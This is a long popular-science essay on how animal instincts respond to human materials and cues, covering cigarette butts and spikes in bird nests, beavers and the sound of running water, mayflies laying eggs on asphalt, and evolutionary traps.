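The finches may be using cigarette butts to satisfy a drive much older than cigarettes. Several species, including starlings, tree swallows and blue tits, add fresh aromatic plants to their nests. Glądalski, Norte and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of experimental nest treatment with herbs on ectoparasites and body condition*, cite a study in Corsica in which female blue tits brought only about ten of the more than 200 available plant species to their nests.

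If some city birds inherit an attraction to plants with certain smells, a smoked filter may trigger it. The filter would then be less novel than it looks, because its main repellent is a plant chemical. The synthetic fibre and the other residues of smoking are new.

This is plausible, but for the Mexican birds it remains a guess. Rodríguez Suárez and colleagues did not know whether house finches and house sparrows add green plants to their nests. They argued that if butts have replaced such plants, the birds must be using smell to find them. Darwin's finches in the Galápagos and song thrushes in New Zealand also use butts, according to a New York Times article excerpted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. That could mean that many species are attracted to repellent smells, or to soft fibre.

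The evidence that the plants themselves work is mixed. In a 2024 experiment, Glądalski and colleagues added lavender, mint, yarrow and another aromatic herb to great tit nests every other day, and gave a second group the same weight of grass. Great tits at the site did not bring herbs themselves, so the researchers controlled the dose. In the 23 broods they analysed, chicks with herbs had about 10 grams more haemoglobin per litre of blood, and their nests had fewer ticks. But neither the total number of parasites nor the share of chicks that fledged differed clearly between the groups.

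Experiments with blue tits have had similarly mixed results. *The design and function of birds' nests*, a review, describes one in which young females' nests with added plants had fewer fleas but more midges and blackflies. In another, added plants did not reduce blowflies. A second review, *Why Care*, notes that experiments have usually found either fewer parasites or healthier chicks, but not both.

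One possible reason is that the plants help chicks directly, perhaps by strengthening their immune systems. In some species the plants may instead be part of courtship, since male starlings bring them until the females begin to lay, and female spotless starlings sometimes throw them out. Biologists still disagree about what the plants are for, so it's hard to say whether cigarette butts serve the same purpose.

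### Poisons that the builder cannot detect

Besides nicotine, butts contain many other substances, including heavy metals and insecticides. Suárez-Rodríguez and Macías Garcia (2014), in *There is no such thing as a free cigarette*, found that house finches with a larger share of butts in their nests hatched and fledged more of their young, and that the chicks had stronger immune responses. But the chicks' blood cells showed more signs of genetic damage. The researchers did not measure whether this affected the chicks' later survival or breeding.

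These are all correlations, and a polluted territory might both supply more butts and damage the birds' cells. A comparison of mothers and fathers makes that explanation less likely. Female house finches build the nest and incubate the eggs alone, while house sparrow pairs share the work. In *Anthropogenic Nest Materials May Increase Breeding Costs for Urban Birds*, researchers counted red blood cells with abnormal nuclei in blood samples from the parents at 57 nests.

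This 2017 study found that damage rose with the amount of butt fibre in the nest for female finches and for sparrows of both sexes, but not for male finches. If polluted surroundings had caused the damage, male finches should have shown the same pattern as their mates. Males of both species had more damage late in the season, when they do much of the feeding. Among finches, it was worst in fathers of large broods, so the effort of feeding chicks may cause some damage too.

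A tick bite gives a finch an immediate reason to act, but damage to her blood cells probably does not. Coyne quotes the biologist Steve Portugal, who suggested that the benefits of the cigarette butts may outweigh the harm, or that the harm may appear later without the adults noticing. So the butts may repel ticks and still leave a finch with fewer descendants.

Familiar materials can carry poisons too. Great tits line their nests with animal hair, which insulates well. HUN-REN's *Veterinary Insecticidal Compounds in Bird Nests* (2026) reports finding fipronil, imidacloprid and permethrin, all common ingredients of flea and tick treatments, in hair from great tit nests. The researchers found insecticides both in the city and in a protected forest far from any settlement. They think the chemicals arrive on the hair of treated pets and livestock, but do not yet know whether the chemicals protect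 chicks from parasites or poison them.

British research suggests that hair from pets treated for fleas may harm chicks. The University of Sussex's *Bird mortality rates rising due to pet treatment chemicals found in nests* describes 103 fur-lined nests of blue and great tits. All contained fipronil, 89% contained imidacloprid, and the researchers linked these insecticides to more chick deaths. The team later found flea-treatment chemicals in most of the unhatched eggs and dead chicks it tested. Finding a chemical in a dead chick does not prove that it killed the chick. If it did, the parents would have had little chance of avoiding it, since treated hair presumably looks and feels like any other hair.

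### Strands that bind the nest and strangle the chick

Hair can also kill birds by entangling them. Peng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological Trap in the Nest*, examined 193 barn swallow nests in China and found human hair or plastic in 38.3% of them. On the densely populated island of Hainan, 42 of 123 nests contained human hair, compared with one of 70 in Heilongjiang in the north. Seven swallows, both adults and nestlings, had died of entanglement, four in human hair on Hainan and three in fishing line in Heilongjiang.

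If each of the seven deaths happened in a different nest, they affected 3.6% of the 193 nests and about 9% of those that contained hair or plastic. The risk may be higher without human help, because the researchers often found live chicks on Hainan with hair around their feet and had to remove it.

This danger existed before plastic. Peng and colleagues cite a report from New Mexico in which all 21 barn swallow nests contained horsehair and at least two nestlings had died tangled in it. Horsehair is long, strong and flexible, which makes it good for holding a nest together but also lets it tighten around a leg or neck.

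The harm to other species can be considerable, according to figures that Peng and colleagues collect. On the Welsh island of Grassholm, plastic rope entangled an estimated 525 gannets over eight years, most of them nestlings. Among white storks in southern Portugal, 91% of 568 nests contained human-made material, and 12% had entangled nestlings. Along the Yellowstone River in Montana, an average of 44.2% of osprey nests contained baling twine each year, and 3.4% of nestlings became entangled.

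The osprey figures show why parents might never learn to avoid twine. If every entangled chick was in a nest with twine, a chick in such a nest had roughly an 8% chance of entanglement. A pair that raised two chicks a year in these nests would see an entanglement about once in seven years, and in the other six the twine would have worked as nest material.

To learn from a chick getting caught in twine, the parent would have to connect this with something it collected weeks earlier. Muth's zebra finches kept their favourite colour of hay after losing all their eggs, so losing one chick may well change a bird's preference even less. A swallow that strangles itself in twine cannot learn from the mistake. If twine is easy to handle, the experience of building with it could even make a bird like it more.

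Peng and colleagues call the hair and plastic an "ecological trap", meaning that using them does the birds more harm than good. The seven deaths show harm, but the researchers did not compare the breeding success of nests with and without these materials. Human hair might also insulate or strengthen a nest, so the net effect is unknown.

### Magpies, crows and anti-bird spikes

Magpies and carrion crows have built nests with the strips of metal spikes that people fix to ledges and roofs to keep birds away (Hiemstra, Moeliker and colleagues, 2023, *Bird nests made from anti-bird spikes*). The birds tear whole strips off buildings. One magpie nest contained at least 1,500 spikes, according to Defector's *There's No Such Thing As Hostile Architecture When You're A Bird*.

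Magpies often build a dome of thorny branches over their nests, which may keep out crows that eat their eggs and young. Hiemstra and colleagues suggest that the spikes serve the same purpose, and they have also seen domes of barbed wire and knitting needles. BirdGuides' *Corvids use anti-bird spikes to line their nests* adds that the spikes seem to point outwards and that cities have few thorny branches. In the crow's nest, the spikes point inwards, according to a post by Hiemstra quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Crows and Magpies Snatch Anti-Bird Spikes to Build Their Nests*. That would make sense if crows use them only to hold the nest together.

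If the suggestion is right, the spikes would be another new material that still serves the inherited function, because metal pins are sharp like thorns. But nobody has tested it. The evidence is three magpie nests and one crow nest found between 2021 and 2023, plus a crow nest from 2009, according to Audubon's *Apparently, Magpies and Crows Are Using Anti-Bird Spikes*. Crows have used other sharp metal for much longer, and *Bird nests made from anti-bird spikes* mentions a crow's nest of barbed wire reported in 1933. Magpies might take the strips only because they are stiff and catch on one another. To test the idea, researchers could offer magpies sharp and blunted strips, see which they put in the dome, and compare how often crows rob the nests.

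*The Neophobia Hypothesis* proposes that human-made objects in nests also benefit birds by deterring predators, because crows and their relatives are wary of anything new. The researchers placed three artificial nests with quail eggs side by side on the ground, one with a shiny teaspoon, one with white feathers and one with neither. Magpies (78 trials) and ravens (60 trials) both went to the plain nest first about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had no preference.

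Familiarity seemed to weaken the effect. Magpies first robbed the nest with the spoon in 16% of trials, compared with 34% for ravens, which the researchers tested at a landfill where spoons were common. The protection was also brief, since the birds eventually robbed almost every nest and typically moved on to the second within two minutes of the first. In another 15 trials the robbers were foxes or a pine marten, which took the first egg from the nest with the spoon in eight trials.

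If crows avoid spiked nests because the nests look odd, the protection should fade as city crows get used to them, but if the sharp points keep crows out, it should last.

Birds that use more ordinary litter may have no good alternative. *Nest composition of blue tits (Cyanistes caeruleus) along an urban gradient* (Roy, Branston and colleagues, 2025) found that city nests contained less moss and grass and more human-made material than forest nests. A larger share of chicks fledged from nests with more moss and grass. The researchers suggest that using litter may be a mistake, or that city birds cannot find enough moss. The lack of moss might not be what harms the chicks, because cities also differ from forests in food and disturbance.

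Roy and colleagues did not measure how much moss was available around the nests. Researchers could put out moss near some city nests and not others. If the birds took it and used less litter, a shortage of moss would better explain the litter in their nests, and comparing the broods would show whether the moss had helped.

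## Beavers and the sound of running water

Unlike city birds, which have to cope with new building materials, beavers still build mostly with branches, mud and stones. But they now build around road culverts and drainage pipes, and in one experiment they built over a loudspeaker.

A beaver dam turns a stream into a pond. *Environmental Factors Influencing Beaver Dam Locations* (Swinnen, Rutten and colleagues, 2019) describes how this helps the beavers. Their burrow or lodge (a house of branches and mud) can have an underwater entrance, which keeps predators out. They can also store winter food in the pond and safely reach more trees, since they prefer to feed within ten metres of water. Some of these benefits arrive months later, so the drive to build needs a more immediate cue.

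### Wilsson's loudspeaker

The best-known candidate is the sound of running water, because of work by the Swedish biologist Lars Wilsson. He and his family lived with beavers from the summer of 1959. In *My Beaver Colony* (Wilsson, 1968), he explains that a bottle-reared animal accepts its keeper as company, so the keeper can study its "inborn" behaviour at close range.

Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build* gives a popular account of Wilsson's results. He reared some young beavers in isolation and released them into running water, where they built nearly perfect dams at the first attempt, whereas the hand-reared weaverbirds had needed weeks of practice. In still or very slow water, the beavers dug themselves into the mud and built nothing.

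Wilsson then played the beavers a recording of running water, and they piled material over the loudspeaker, even when it stood on dry concrete. In another test, water escaped silently through a clear pipe in their dam while a loudspeaker played the sound. The beavers covered the loudspeaker and ignored the leak, although they could see it. This doesn't show that the loudspeaker was a supernormal stimulus, because the leak it competed with was silent.

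A heap of mud and sticks presumably muffles a loudspeaker. If so, the drop in noise gives the beaver the same feedback as a real repair, without saving any water.

The popular accounts differ on what the beavers built. Gizmodo reports that the beavers in still water started building when they heard the recording, but usually didn't make dams. Mental Floss calls the heap on the concrete a dam, and does not say how many beavers heard the recording or how often. It credits io9, a site that later became part of Gizmodo, so the two accounts are probably not independent.

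In Wilsson's theory, sound was one of several causes of building. *Building activity of beavers* (Żurowski, 1992) summarises a longer study that Wilsson published in 1971. Wilsson held that building peaks in autumn and also depends on pregnancy and the presence of young. In his account, beavers start building a lodge when rising water floods the nest in their burrow. Lodge building then activates the impulse to build a dam, and the sound of flowing water stimulates that impulse.

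### Two things the drive might specify

The loudspeaker tests suggest that a beaver inherits something like the rule "stop the noise", though the rule could instead be "keep the water deep". In a natural stream the two rules often lead to the same dam, because water pouring through a gap makes a noise and also lowers the pond. They predict different behavior when a beaver hears running water but the pond stays deep, or when the pond drains silently.

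| Situation | "Stop the noise" | "Keep the water deep" |
|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker on a dry floor | Build over it | Ignore it |
| Silent pipe draining a pond | Ignore it | Build if the pond gets too shallow |
| Noisy but deep river | Build a dam | Leave it alone |
| Slow, quiet, shallow ditch | Leave it alone | Build a dam |

Wilsson's results fit the first rule in the top two rows. The evidence in the second row is less clear, because the accounts do not include the pond's depth and a beaver with plenty of water might ignore a leak under either rule. The other two situations are common in the wild.

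### Quiet ditches and noisy rivers

Żurowski watched beavers in two lake districts in northern Poland from 1974 to 1990, after they were reintroduced there. The beavers built 27 dams at 17 sites, 18 of them on drainage ditches and nine on small rivers. Only one site had water he could hear before there was a dam. The water there ran fast over stones, and the beavers repeatedly tried to dam it in autumn, but anglers destroyed their work. At the other 16 sites, the water moved very slowly and became audible only after the beavers dammed it.

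He found the reverse on the lower Krutynia, a river five to ten metres wide and more than a metre deep. Several groups of beavers lived there, and willows on the banks supplied plenty of winter food. Branches and other obstacles made the water noisy in many places, but he never found the beavers building a dam.

Both observations fit "keep the water deep", but the quiet ditches are the better evidence. Beavers may have left the Krutynia alone because it was too wide or strong to dam, regardless of the noise. The ditches avoid this ambiguity because beavers built there without any obvious noise to stop. However, Żurowski relied on his own hearing, and a beaver in the water may hear a trickle that a person on the bank cannot.

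The timing of some dams also suggests that sound alone does not trigger building. On one forest brook, beavers at two sites used up the winter food around their ponds and then built another dam a few dozen metres downstream. The new pools gave them access to fresh trees. When spring floods washed out one of these dams, the beavers rebuilt it three times during the autumn feeding season, twice in a different place. If the noise of the brook had been enough to make them build, they would have had no reason to wait until the food ran out.

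When beavers built lodges also depended on their circumstances. At 23 of 47 new sites they built one at once, but at others they took up to eight years. One beaver lived alone for six years in shallow burrows that often caved in. A second beaver arrived in 1987. Żurowski recorded the voices of four kits the next May, and the family built a lodge that autumn.

Żurowski concluded that safety is the main motive for all beaver building. This plausibly explains the purpose of building, but not which cues trigger it. Those cues might include shallow water, a collapsing burrow or the presence of kits.

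Swinnen and colleagues measured one of these cues, water depth, in lowland Belgium and just across the Dutch border. They compared 18 stretches of water where beavers had built dams with 13 territories where beavers lived without a dam. Depth alone correctly classified 30 of the 31 sites (97%). Beavers usually built where the summer depth was below 68 cm and rarely where it was greater. Their dams raised the water by 47 cm on average. *Beaver*, a review of how the animals change rivers, gives a similar limit of about 70 cm.

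Water also flowed more slowly near the dams than in territories without them. Slower water is usually quieter, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if beavers were simply attracted to noise. But shallow streams also tend to be narrow, with low banks, and the Belgian dam sites had all these features, so the comparison cannot show whether beavers respond to depth itself or build wherever a dam is easy to build. The researchers also had to estimate the original depth from the stream just below each dam, because the dam had already changed the water above it.

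Jordan Kennedy tracked when beavers built dams on Blackfeet land in the foothills of the Rocky Mountains, where spring floods wash the dams away every year. Martinez Beavers' *Beavers Go to Harvard* quotes an article about her work. Colonies in the same area started rebuilding at different times, each once the flow at its own site had fallen far enough. Kennedy calls flow a very strong trigger, but says that if the sound of running water were all that mattered, beavers would try to dam Niagara Falls. She thinks several conditions must be right at once. A falling stream becomes both shallower and easier to dam, so her observation also doesn't show whether beavers rebuild because they need deeper water or because building has become easier.

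### A beaver that avoided the noise

Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, came closer to separating the possible cues by studying one young beaver in and around an experimental pond. The beaver did not respond consistently to changes in water level, but made great efforts to avoid flowing water. When Hartman separated the flow from its sound, the beaver avoided changes in sound generally and the sound of flowing water in particular.

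In Żurowski's account of this experiment, the beaver fled to a safer den when he heard the water and never built in response. Żurowski suggests that the noise was simply strange to the beaver. The result counts against the idea that the sound of water automatically starts building. It also counts against "keep the water deep", since the water level had no consistent effect. But the result comes from a single young beaver, which may have lacked the other conditions for building if Wilsson was right about season and breeding.

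Hartman's beaver and Wilsson's may both have found the sound of running water unpleasant at home. A beaver with a safer den nearby might leave to get away from the noise, while one with nowhere better to go might cover the source with mud and sticks. This is a guess, but it would explain why the same sound led to flight in one enclosure and building in another.

### Depth to start a dam, sound to mend it

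A combination of the two rules fits the evidence better than either alone. Shallow water, together with the season, the food supply and the presence of young, would make a beaver ready to build. It would then use sound to find where the work is needed. Żurowski similarly suggests that running water may signal damage to an existing dam. Discover Wildlife describes how such a signal could guide repairs. Water trickles over the lowest point of the dam, and the sound brings the beavers to patch it. The patch raises the pond a little, so water spills over the next lowest point, and they patch that too.

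This lets a beaver build a long, level dam without picturing the finished structure, much as Lorenz imagined a bird building its nest. A beaver might trust its ears over its eyes because a leak in a real dam is often under water or buried in sticks, and beavers work mostly at night. Before there were smooth pipes, serious silent leaks were probably rare.

The combination does not explain every case. Wilsson's beavers built over a loudspeaker on dry concrete, where there was no dam to mend, and Żurowski accepts that sound can start a dam in some situations. Martinez Beavers adds that orphaned beavers in human care constantly build "dams" out of boots, newspapers and coffee cups. If that is right, some building needs neither a stream nor a shallow pond. These are a blogger's remarks, not an experiment, but the behavior they describe resembles that of Muth's finches with cat litter.

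Learning may also play a part. The same blogger watched wild beavers in a tidal creek at Martinez, California, and reports that some very bad builders improved over time. A misplaced stick washes away, and in a tidal creek the dam has to withstand the tide twice a day. Wilsson's hand-reared beavers show that a beaver can build a dam without being taught, but it could still get better with practice.

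Wilsson's loudspeaker experiment showed that sound can control where a captive beaver puts its material. He changed the sound and watched the response, so his experiment is stronger evidence of cause than the Polish and Belgian surveys. But it cannot show how much sound matters when depth, food and season vary too. Sound is only one part of the drive, which the popular story overlooks.

### Pipes that hide the leak

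Beavers often plug the culverts that carry streams under roads. The road embankment is already a long barrier with one gap in it, so a beaver that blocks the culvert gets a large pond for little work. The drive serves its function very well here, at the expense of the road's owners.

To prevent flooding without killing the beavers, people install flow devices, which are pipes and fences that keep water moving past a dam or through a culvert. *The Evolution of Flow Devices Used to Reduce Flooding by Beavers* (Taylor and Singleton, 2014) traces the idea to a 1922 government bulletin that recommended laying a pipe through the dam with its intake in deep water, so that no current would show at the surface. By 1963 wildlife managers in New Hampshire were using pipes with a plugged upstream end and holes along the side, which let the water in slowly and quietly.

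A modern device has a flexible pipe that runs through the dam to an underwater intake some distance upstream. A wire cage, typically 1.8 metres across, surrounds the intake so that beavers cannot reach the opening or feel the water moving into it. In shallow ponds, an opening on the underside reduces noise and movement further. The pipe rises in a hump where it crosses the dam, and the height of the hump sets the level of the pond.

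At a culvert, the installers also put a fence in front of the inlet. Beavers may dam the fence, but according to *Fence and Pipe Flow Device* (2024), the pond does not rise, because the pipe keeps draining it.

Beavers can block simpler devices if they can still find the flow. Taylor and Singleton describe wire guards fitted directly over culverts, which beavers could dam heavily enough to stop the water completely. Cylindrical wire extensions gave beavers a larger area to block but didn't make the inlet quieter. Michael Callahan, who installs flow devices, reported that 30% of these extensions failed, and he stopped using them. He had much more success with trapezium-shaped fences, though beavers dammed some of those too.

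For current designs, the Beaver Institute's *Protect Infrastructure* gives success rates of 95% for culvert fences and 99% for a fence combined with a pipe. Beavers: Wetlands & Wildlife's *Manage Flooding* cites a 2006 report in which 93% of clients were satisfied with professional installations. Both organisations promote these devices, and client satisfaction does not measure whether a pipe stays open. The rates also exclude some of the hardest sites. Callahan resorted to trapping at 69 sites, 16% of the total, where the landscape did not suit a device or the owner would not accept beavers or a change in water level.

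The success of these devices does not prove that beavers respond only to noise. A cage would stop a beaver from blocking the intake even if it knew exactly where the water was going. Culvert fences without a pipe also have a high reported success rate, and they do little to hide the flow. Taylor and Singleton say that trappers and managers have long taken for granted that the sound and movement of water attract beavers. This matches their own experience, but they found no scientific evidence that flowing water makes all beavers build.

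Most devices also leave the beavers with enough water. The Beaver Institute says that the intake of a fence and pipe device needs a pool at least three feet (about 90 cm) deep, whereas the Belgian beavers usually built in water shallower than 68 cm. A beaver following the rule "keep the water deep" would therefore have little reason to act, whether or not it noticed the leak.

Callahan attributed most of the failures to new dams that beavers built downstream of the device. To make this less likely, he advised lowering the pond no further than necessary to prevent damage. At eight sites where the pond had to drop by more than a foot, he trapped some of the beavers first. His advice makes sense if beavers respond to losing depth, but the sound of water leaving the pipe might also attract them. An experiment could help separate the two explanations by fitting ponds with equally quiet pipes and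 draining some to 40 cm and others only to 90 cm.

A well-placed pipe does the beavers little harm. They fail to mend the leak, but the dam still serves its purpose because the pond stays deep enough to cover the entrance to their lodge.

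## Beetles, mayflies and caddisflies that meet bottles, asphalt and plastic

A beaver that covers a loudspeaker with mud wastes only a little effort. A drive can harm an animal far more when it depends on one or two cues and nothing afterwards corrects a mistake. The clearest examples are insects, but the idea comes from experiments with birds and fish.

Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that an innate response depends on only a few features of a situation, even when the animal can perceive the others. He called these features sign stimuli. Robins defending a territory, for example, attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

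### Oversized eggs and exaggerated bills

Gulls will sit on rounded objects of very different sizes and colours. In the 1950s and 1960s Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, made about 200 fake eggs and tested them in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls did not retrieve a flat egg from beside the nest, and square ones were unpopular, but they made great efforts to retrieve a big one with rounded corners.

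A preference for bigger eggs can persist without an upper limit because real eggs vary only so much in size. If larger eggs are usually more worth saving, selection favours gulls that prefer the larger of two real eggs, but it cannot affect how they would respond to an egg bigger than any gull lays.

*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, a study of fish that live in empty snail shells, explains such preferences in a similar way. They can evolve when the benefit of choosing slightly exaggerated objects outweighs the harm of choosing excessively exaggerated ones. The researchers offered the fish printed shells with features up to three standard deviations above the average. Most often, the preference kept rising to the end of that range. Shells that extreme could still occur in nature, so we don't know how the fish would respond to shells outside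 the natural range.

Tinbergen's most famous models were cardboard gull heads. Herring gull chicks peck at a red patch on the parent's yellow bill, and he varied the patch on the models to see what made the chicks peck. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, notes that Tinbergen and Perdeck later got more pecks with an extremely long, thin bill than with a normal one. Chicks also pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a parent's bill.

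The early evidence for the red patch was less clear than textbooks suggest. Machteld (2013) recounts on a biology blog that Tinbergen left his data sheets and models in Leiden, and that the biologist Carel ten Cate later noticed they did not match the published accounts. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen blamed this on having shown the red model more often than the others, so he adjusted the figures and eventually described an experiment he had never carried out.

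Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions with replicas of Tinbergen's models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, it again did not rank first. When they showed all the models equally often, the chicks preferred red. Tinbergen's correction was therefore roughly right, although he had no experiment to justify it. The chicks had lost interest in the red model as they saw more of it, so even this innate response weakened with repetition.

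Exaggerating a stimulus does not always strengthen the response. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) tested whether the begging calls of cuckoo chicks would make barn swallows bring more food. The swallows did not bring more, and males brought less. Barn swallows rarely raise cuckoos, so a call that works on the cuckoo's usual hosts may sound wrong to them.

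### Jewel beetles on beer bottles

Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported in *Beetles on the Bottle* that male Australian jewel beetles were trying to mate with "stubbies", which are short brown beer bottles. After finding three males on discarded stubbies, the researchers placed four more bottles on open ground where flying males could see them. Two of these attracted beetles within half an hour. According to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed it.

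Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the bottles and to the light reflected from small bumps on the glass. A female is also large and brown, with dimpled wing covers. The bottles had long been dry and the males did not gather at the open end, so beer was not the attraction. The males ignored beer cans and wine bottles of a slightly different brown. This fits the suggestion, but cans and wine bottles differ from stubbies in several ways at once. Offering smooth stubbies, or bumpy ones in another colour, would separate the two cues.

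A stubby is much bigger than a female beetle, so it may be a supernormal stimulus. But the test with four bottles did not include a real female. The males may have preferred bottles to females, or they may have accepted bottles because they were the closest match available.

WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) reports that one male beetle stayed on a bottle while ants bit his genitals. Before there were bottles, anything with the right colour and texture was probably a female, so there would have been little selection for males that could recognise failure.

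In some animals, experience makes an innate response more selective. Tinbergen describes a male cichlid fish, raised alone, that courted models as simple as a silvery ball. Males raised normally never courted any model, however lifelike. It would be worth testing whether mating with a real female also makes a jewel beetle harder to fool.

### Mayflies that lay their eggs on roads

Light is polarised when its waves vibrate mainly in one direction. Light reflected from water tends to be polarised horizontally, and many water insects use this cue to find somewhere to lay eggs. Dry asphalt also polarises light horizontally.

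*Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes a study of six mayfly species beside a creek near Budapest. The mayflies swarmed and mated above a nearby road, and females laid their eggs on it. A female's packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all the eggs laid on the asphalt died.

To find out what attracted the mayflies, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted landings on a ten-centimetre square of each for 30 seconds at a time. The table shows the sum of 24 such counts for one species on an evening in May 1997. The same insect could be counted more than once.

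| Surface | Brightness compared with foil | Share of reflected light that was polarised | Landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | 651 |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | 29 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | 2 |

The black cloth was about as dark as the plastic, and the foil was also shiny, so neither darkness nor shine alone can explain the difference. On another evening, a slightly shiny black cloth that polarised 15% of the light had 38 landings, while the plastic had 217. The plastic attracted no mayflies when the researchers held it vertically. That fits the idea that mayflies respond to horizontal polarisation, although a vertical sheet also gives a swarm no surface to fly over.

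When the researchers slowly moved the black sheet, the swarm followed it. Mayflies netted and released over another material flew back to the plastic, but those released over a second black sheet carried on mating and laying eggs. After the evening's swarming, the mayflies rested on all the materials alike, so polarisation seems to control where they reproduce but not where they rest.

*Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* later compared dark surfaces with different textures. Smooth black plastic got the most mayfly landings, while matt black plastic moulded to the texture of a rose petal got almost none. The rough surface polarises light only weakly.

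Kriska and colleagues call asphalt a supernormal stimulus compared with a creek. Ripples on the creek vary the direction of polarisation, and light coming back out of the water makes the reflection less polarised. Asphalt absorbs the light that enters it, so only the polarised reflection reaches the insect. But the researchers did not test creek water alongside their sheets, and the road had other advantages. It lay under open sky, which mayflies need for mating, and its warmth let them continue for about 15 minutes longer than at the creek. The researchers cite a more direct test in which dragonflies were more attracted to crude oil than to water.

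Many water insects leave soon after landing on an unsuitable surface, but the mayflies stayed. Kriska and colleagues suggest that the strong visual cue may have suppressed the signals from their other senses. It is also possible that mayflies do not check the surface after landing, because hardly any dry surface in their evolutionary past looked so much like water.

Artificial lights can lead mayflies to such a surface. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) describes a bridge over the Danube whose lamps draw swarms away from the river. Polarised light from the asphalt then triggers egg-laying.

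### How an evolutionary trap forms

Biologists call cases like these evolutionary traps. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) defines them as cases where a sudden change breaks the link between a cue and its usual outcome, so that animals that keep responding to the cue survive or reproduce less well. A trap that affects the choice of where to live is called an ecological trap. *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013) applied the idea to many kinds of behaviour. National Geographic (2013) illustrated this work with a Cuban tree frog trying to eat a Christmas light.

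A trap can form when a bad option becomes more attractive, when an attractive option becomes worse, or when both happen at once. A new road beside a creek adds a bad but attractive place to lay eggs. Hair from a pet treated for fleas looks the same to a great tit as untreated hair, but may be dangerous.

Researchers have to compare a habitat with the alternatives to show that it is an ecological trap. Robertson's *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence* defines such a trap as a habitat that animals prefer even though they do worse in it than in others available to them. Robertson warns that much of the evidence cited for traps may be weak. Dead mayfly eggs on a road show that laying there is a mistake, but researchers would still need to show that mayflies prefer the road to the creek.

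Ecologists call it an equal-preference trap when animals like the bad option as much as a good one, and a severe trap when they like it more. Suppose a mayfly can lay her eggs in any of nine pools or on one stretch of asphalt. If she likes all ten places equally, she has a one in ten chance of losing her eggs, and each additional pool lowers that risk. If she strongly prefers asphalt, she will probably choose it even with ninety pools available.

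### Exaggerated cues and shared cues

This is why a cue that people can exaggerate without limit fails differently from one that a new object only matches. If an animal always prefers more of the cue, people can make an object it prefers to every natural one, and the trap becomes severe. If the new object has the cue only to the same degree as the natural one, the animal should, other things being equal, choose each about as often as it encounters it.

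The two failures also need different remedies. An insect that is too strongly attracted to highly polarised light could evolve an upper limit on the polarisation it will approach. In *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) report that natural water polarises 30% to 70% of the light it reflects, while man-made objects commonly polarise 80% to 99%. An insect with a limit of 75% would avoid most of those objects and still find water.

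But a limit does not help when asphalt and water polarise light to a similar degree. Kriska and colleagues found that the dry asphalt near Budapest polarised about 31% of the light, which is within the range for water. Polarisation varies with the viewing angle, so the same road can also look more extreme than water. At angles where the two look alike, an insect would need a second cue, such as the feel of the surface.

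### How animals get out of a trap

An animal can learn to escape an evolutionary trap only if it survives the mistake, notices that something went wrong and gets another chance. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) notes that animals often respond to something new in a way that used to work, so the first encounter is usually the most dangerous. Adult mayflies live very briefly, and a female that has dropped her eggs on a road gains nothing by learning to avoid asphalt.

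A population can also escape by natural selection if individuals differ in how they respond and the differences are heritable. *Temporal variation in sex pheromone release from individual Chilo suppressalis*, a 2026 study of a rice pest, gives a possible example. Researchers tested male moths after five years of mass trapping with an artificial female scent that contained two chemicals in a ratio of 10 to 1. Males now responded more strongly to other ratios, 30 to 1 at one site and 7 to 1 at another. But the response to 30 to 1 fell at the second site, so local conditions may also have influenced the changes.

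Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues looked for similar changes in Mexican dragonflies and damselflies. They put four metal trays at sites in four places, from a forest reserve to a town full of cars, which also polarise light. Two trays were green and polarised about 80% of the light, and two had a steel base and polarised about 20%. One of each kind contained water. They expected town insects to avoid the strongly polarising trays more than reserve insects would.

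The study found no clear difference between the places. Of the four most common species, two showed no preference among the trays, and one damselfly species slightly preferred green. Many species living nearby ignored all four trays. Perhaps the traps catch too few insects, or harm them too little, for avoidance to evolve. The vulnerable species may also have already disappeared from the town, or these insects may rely on other cues as well. The study could easily have missed a difference, because it recorded only 136 insects and none of the most common species lived in all four places.

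Almost all the visitors were males, so the study provides little evidence about where females lay eggs. The one female dragonfly seen laying eggs used both trays with water, including the one that polarised little light. She may have been checking for water itself. One female is weak evidence, but such a check would keep an insect from laying on dry asphalt, however strongly it polarised light.

Fish can check a piece of plastic several times before swallowing it. *Can Fish Escape the Evolutionary Trap Induced by Microplastics?* (2025) reports that their behaviour depended first on how the particles looked and smelled, and then on how they felt in the mouth. A fish fooled by a particle's look or smell can therefore still reject it once it is in the mouth.

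### Caddisflies that build with whatever fits

Caddisfly larvae live in streams, and many build a portable case by gluing sand grains or bits of plant together with silk. The case hides the larva and protects it from predators such as trout. The larva handles the pieces one at a time, so it can feel each one before using it.

This makes the larvae very flexible about what they build with. The French artist Hubert Duprat gave some of them gold flakes and precious stones, which they built into cases. Wild larvae also use plastic. Hiemstra (2025) searched museum collections and found it in cases up to half a century old. Pfister (2025) cites surveys that found plastic in up to 7% of the larvae sampled in one British river catchment and 59% of those from a tributary of the Rhine.

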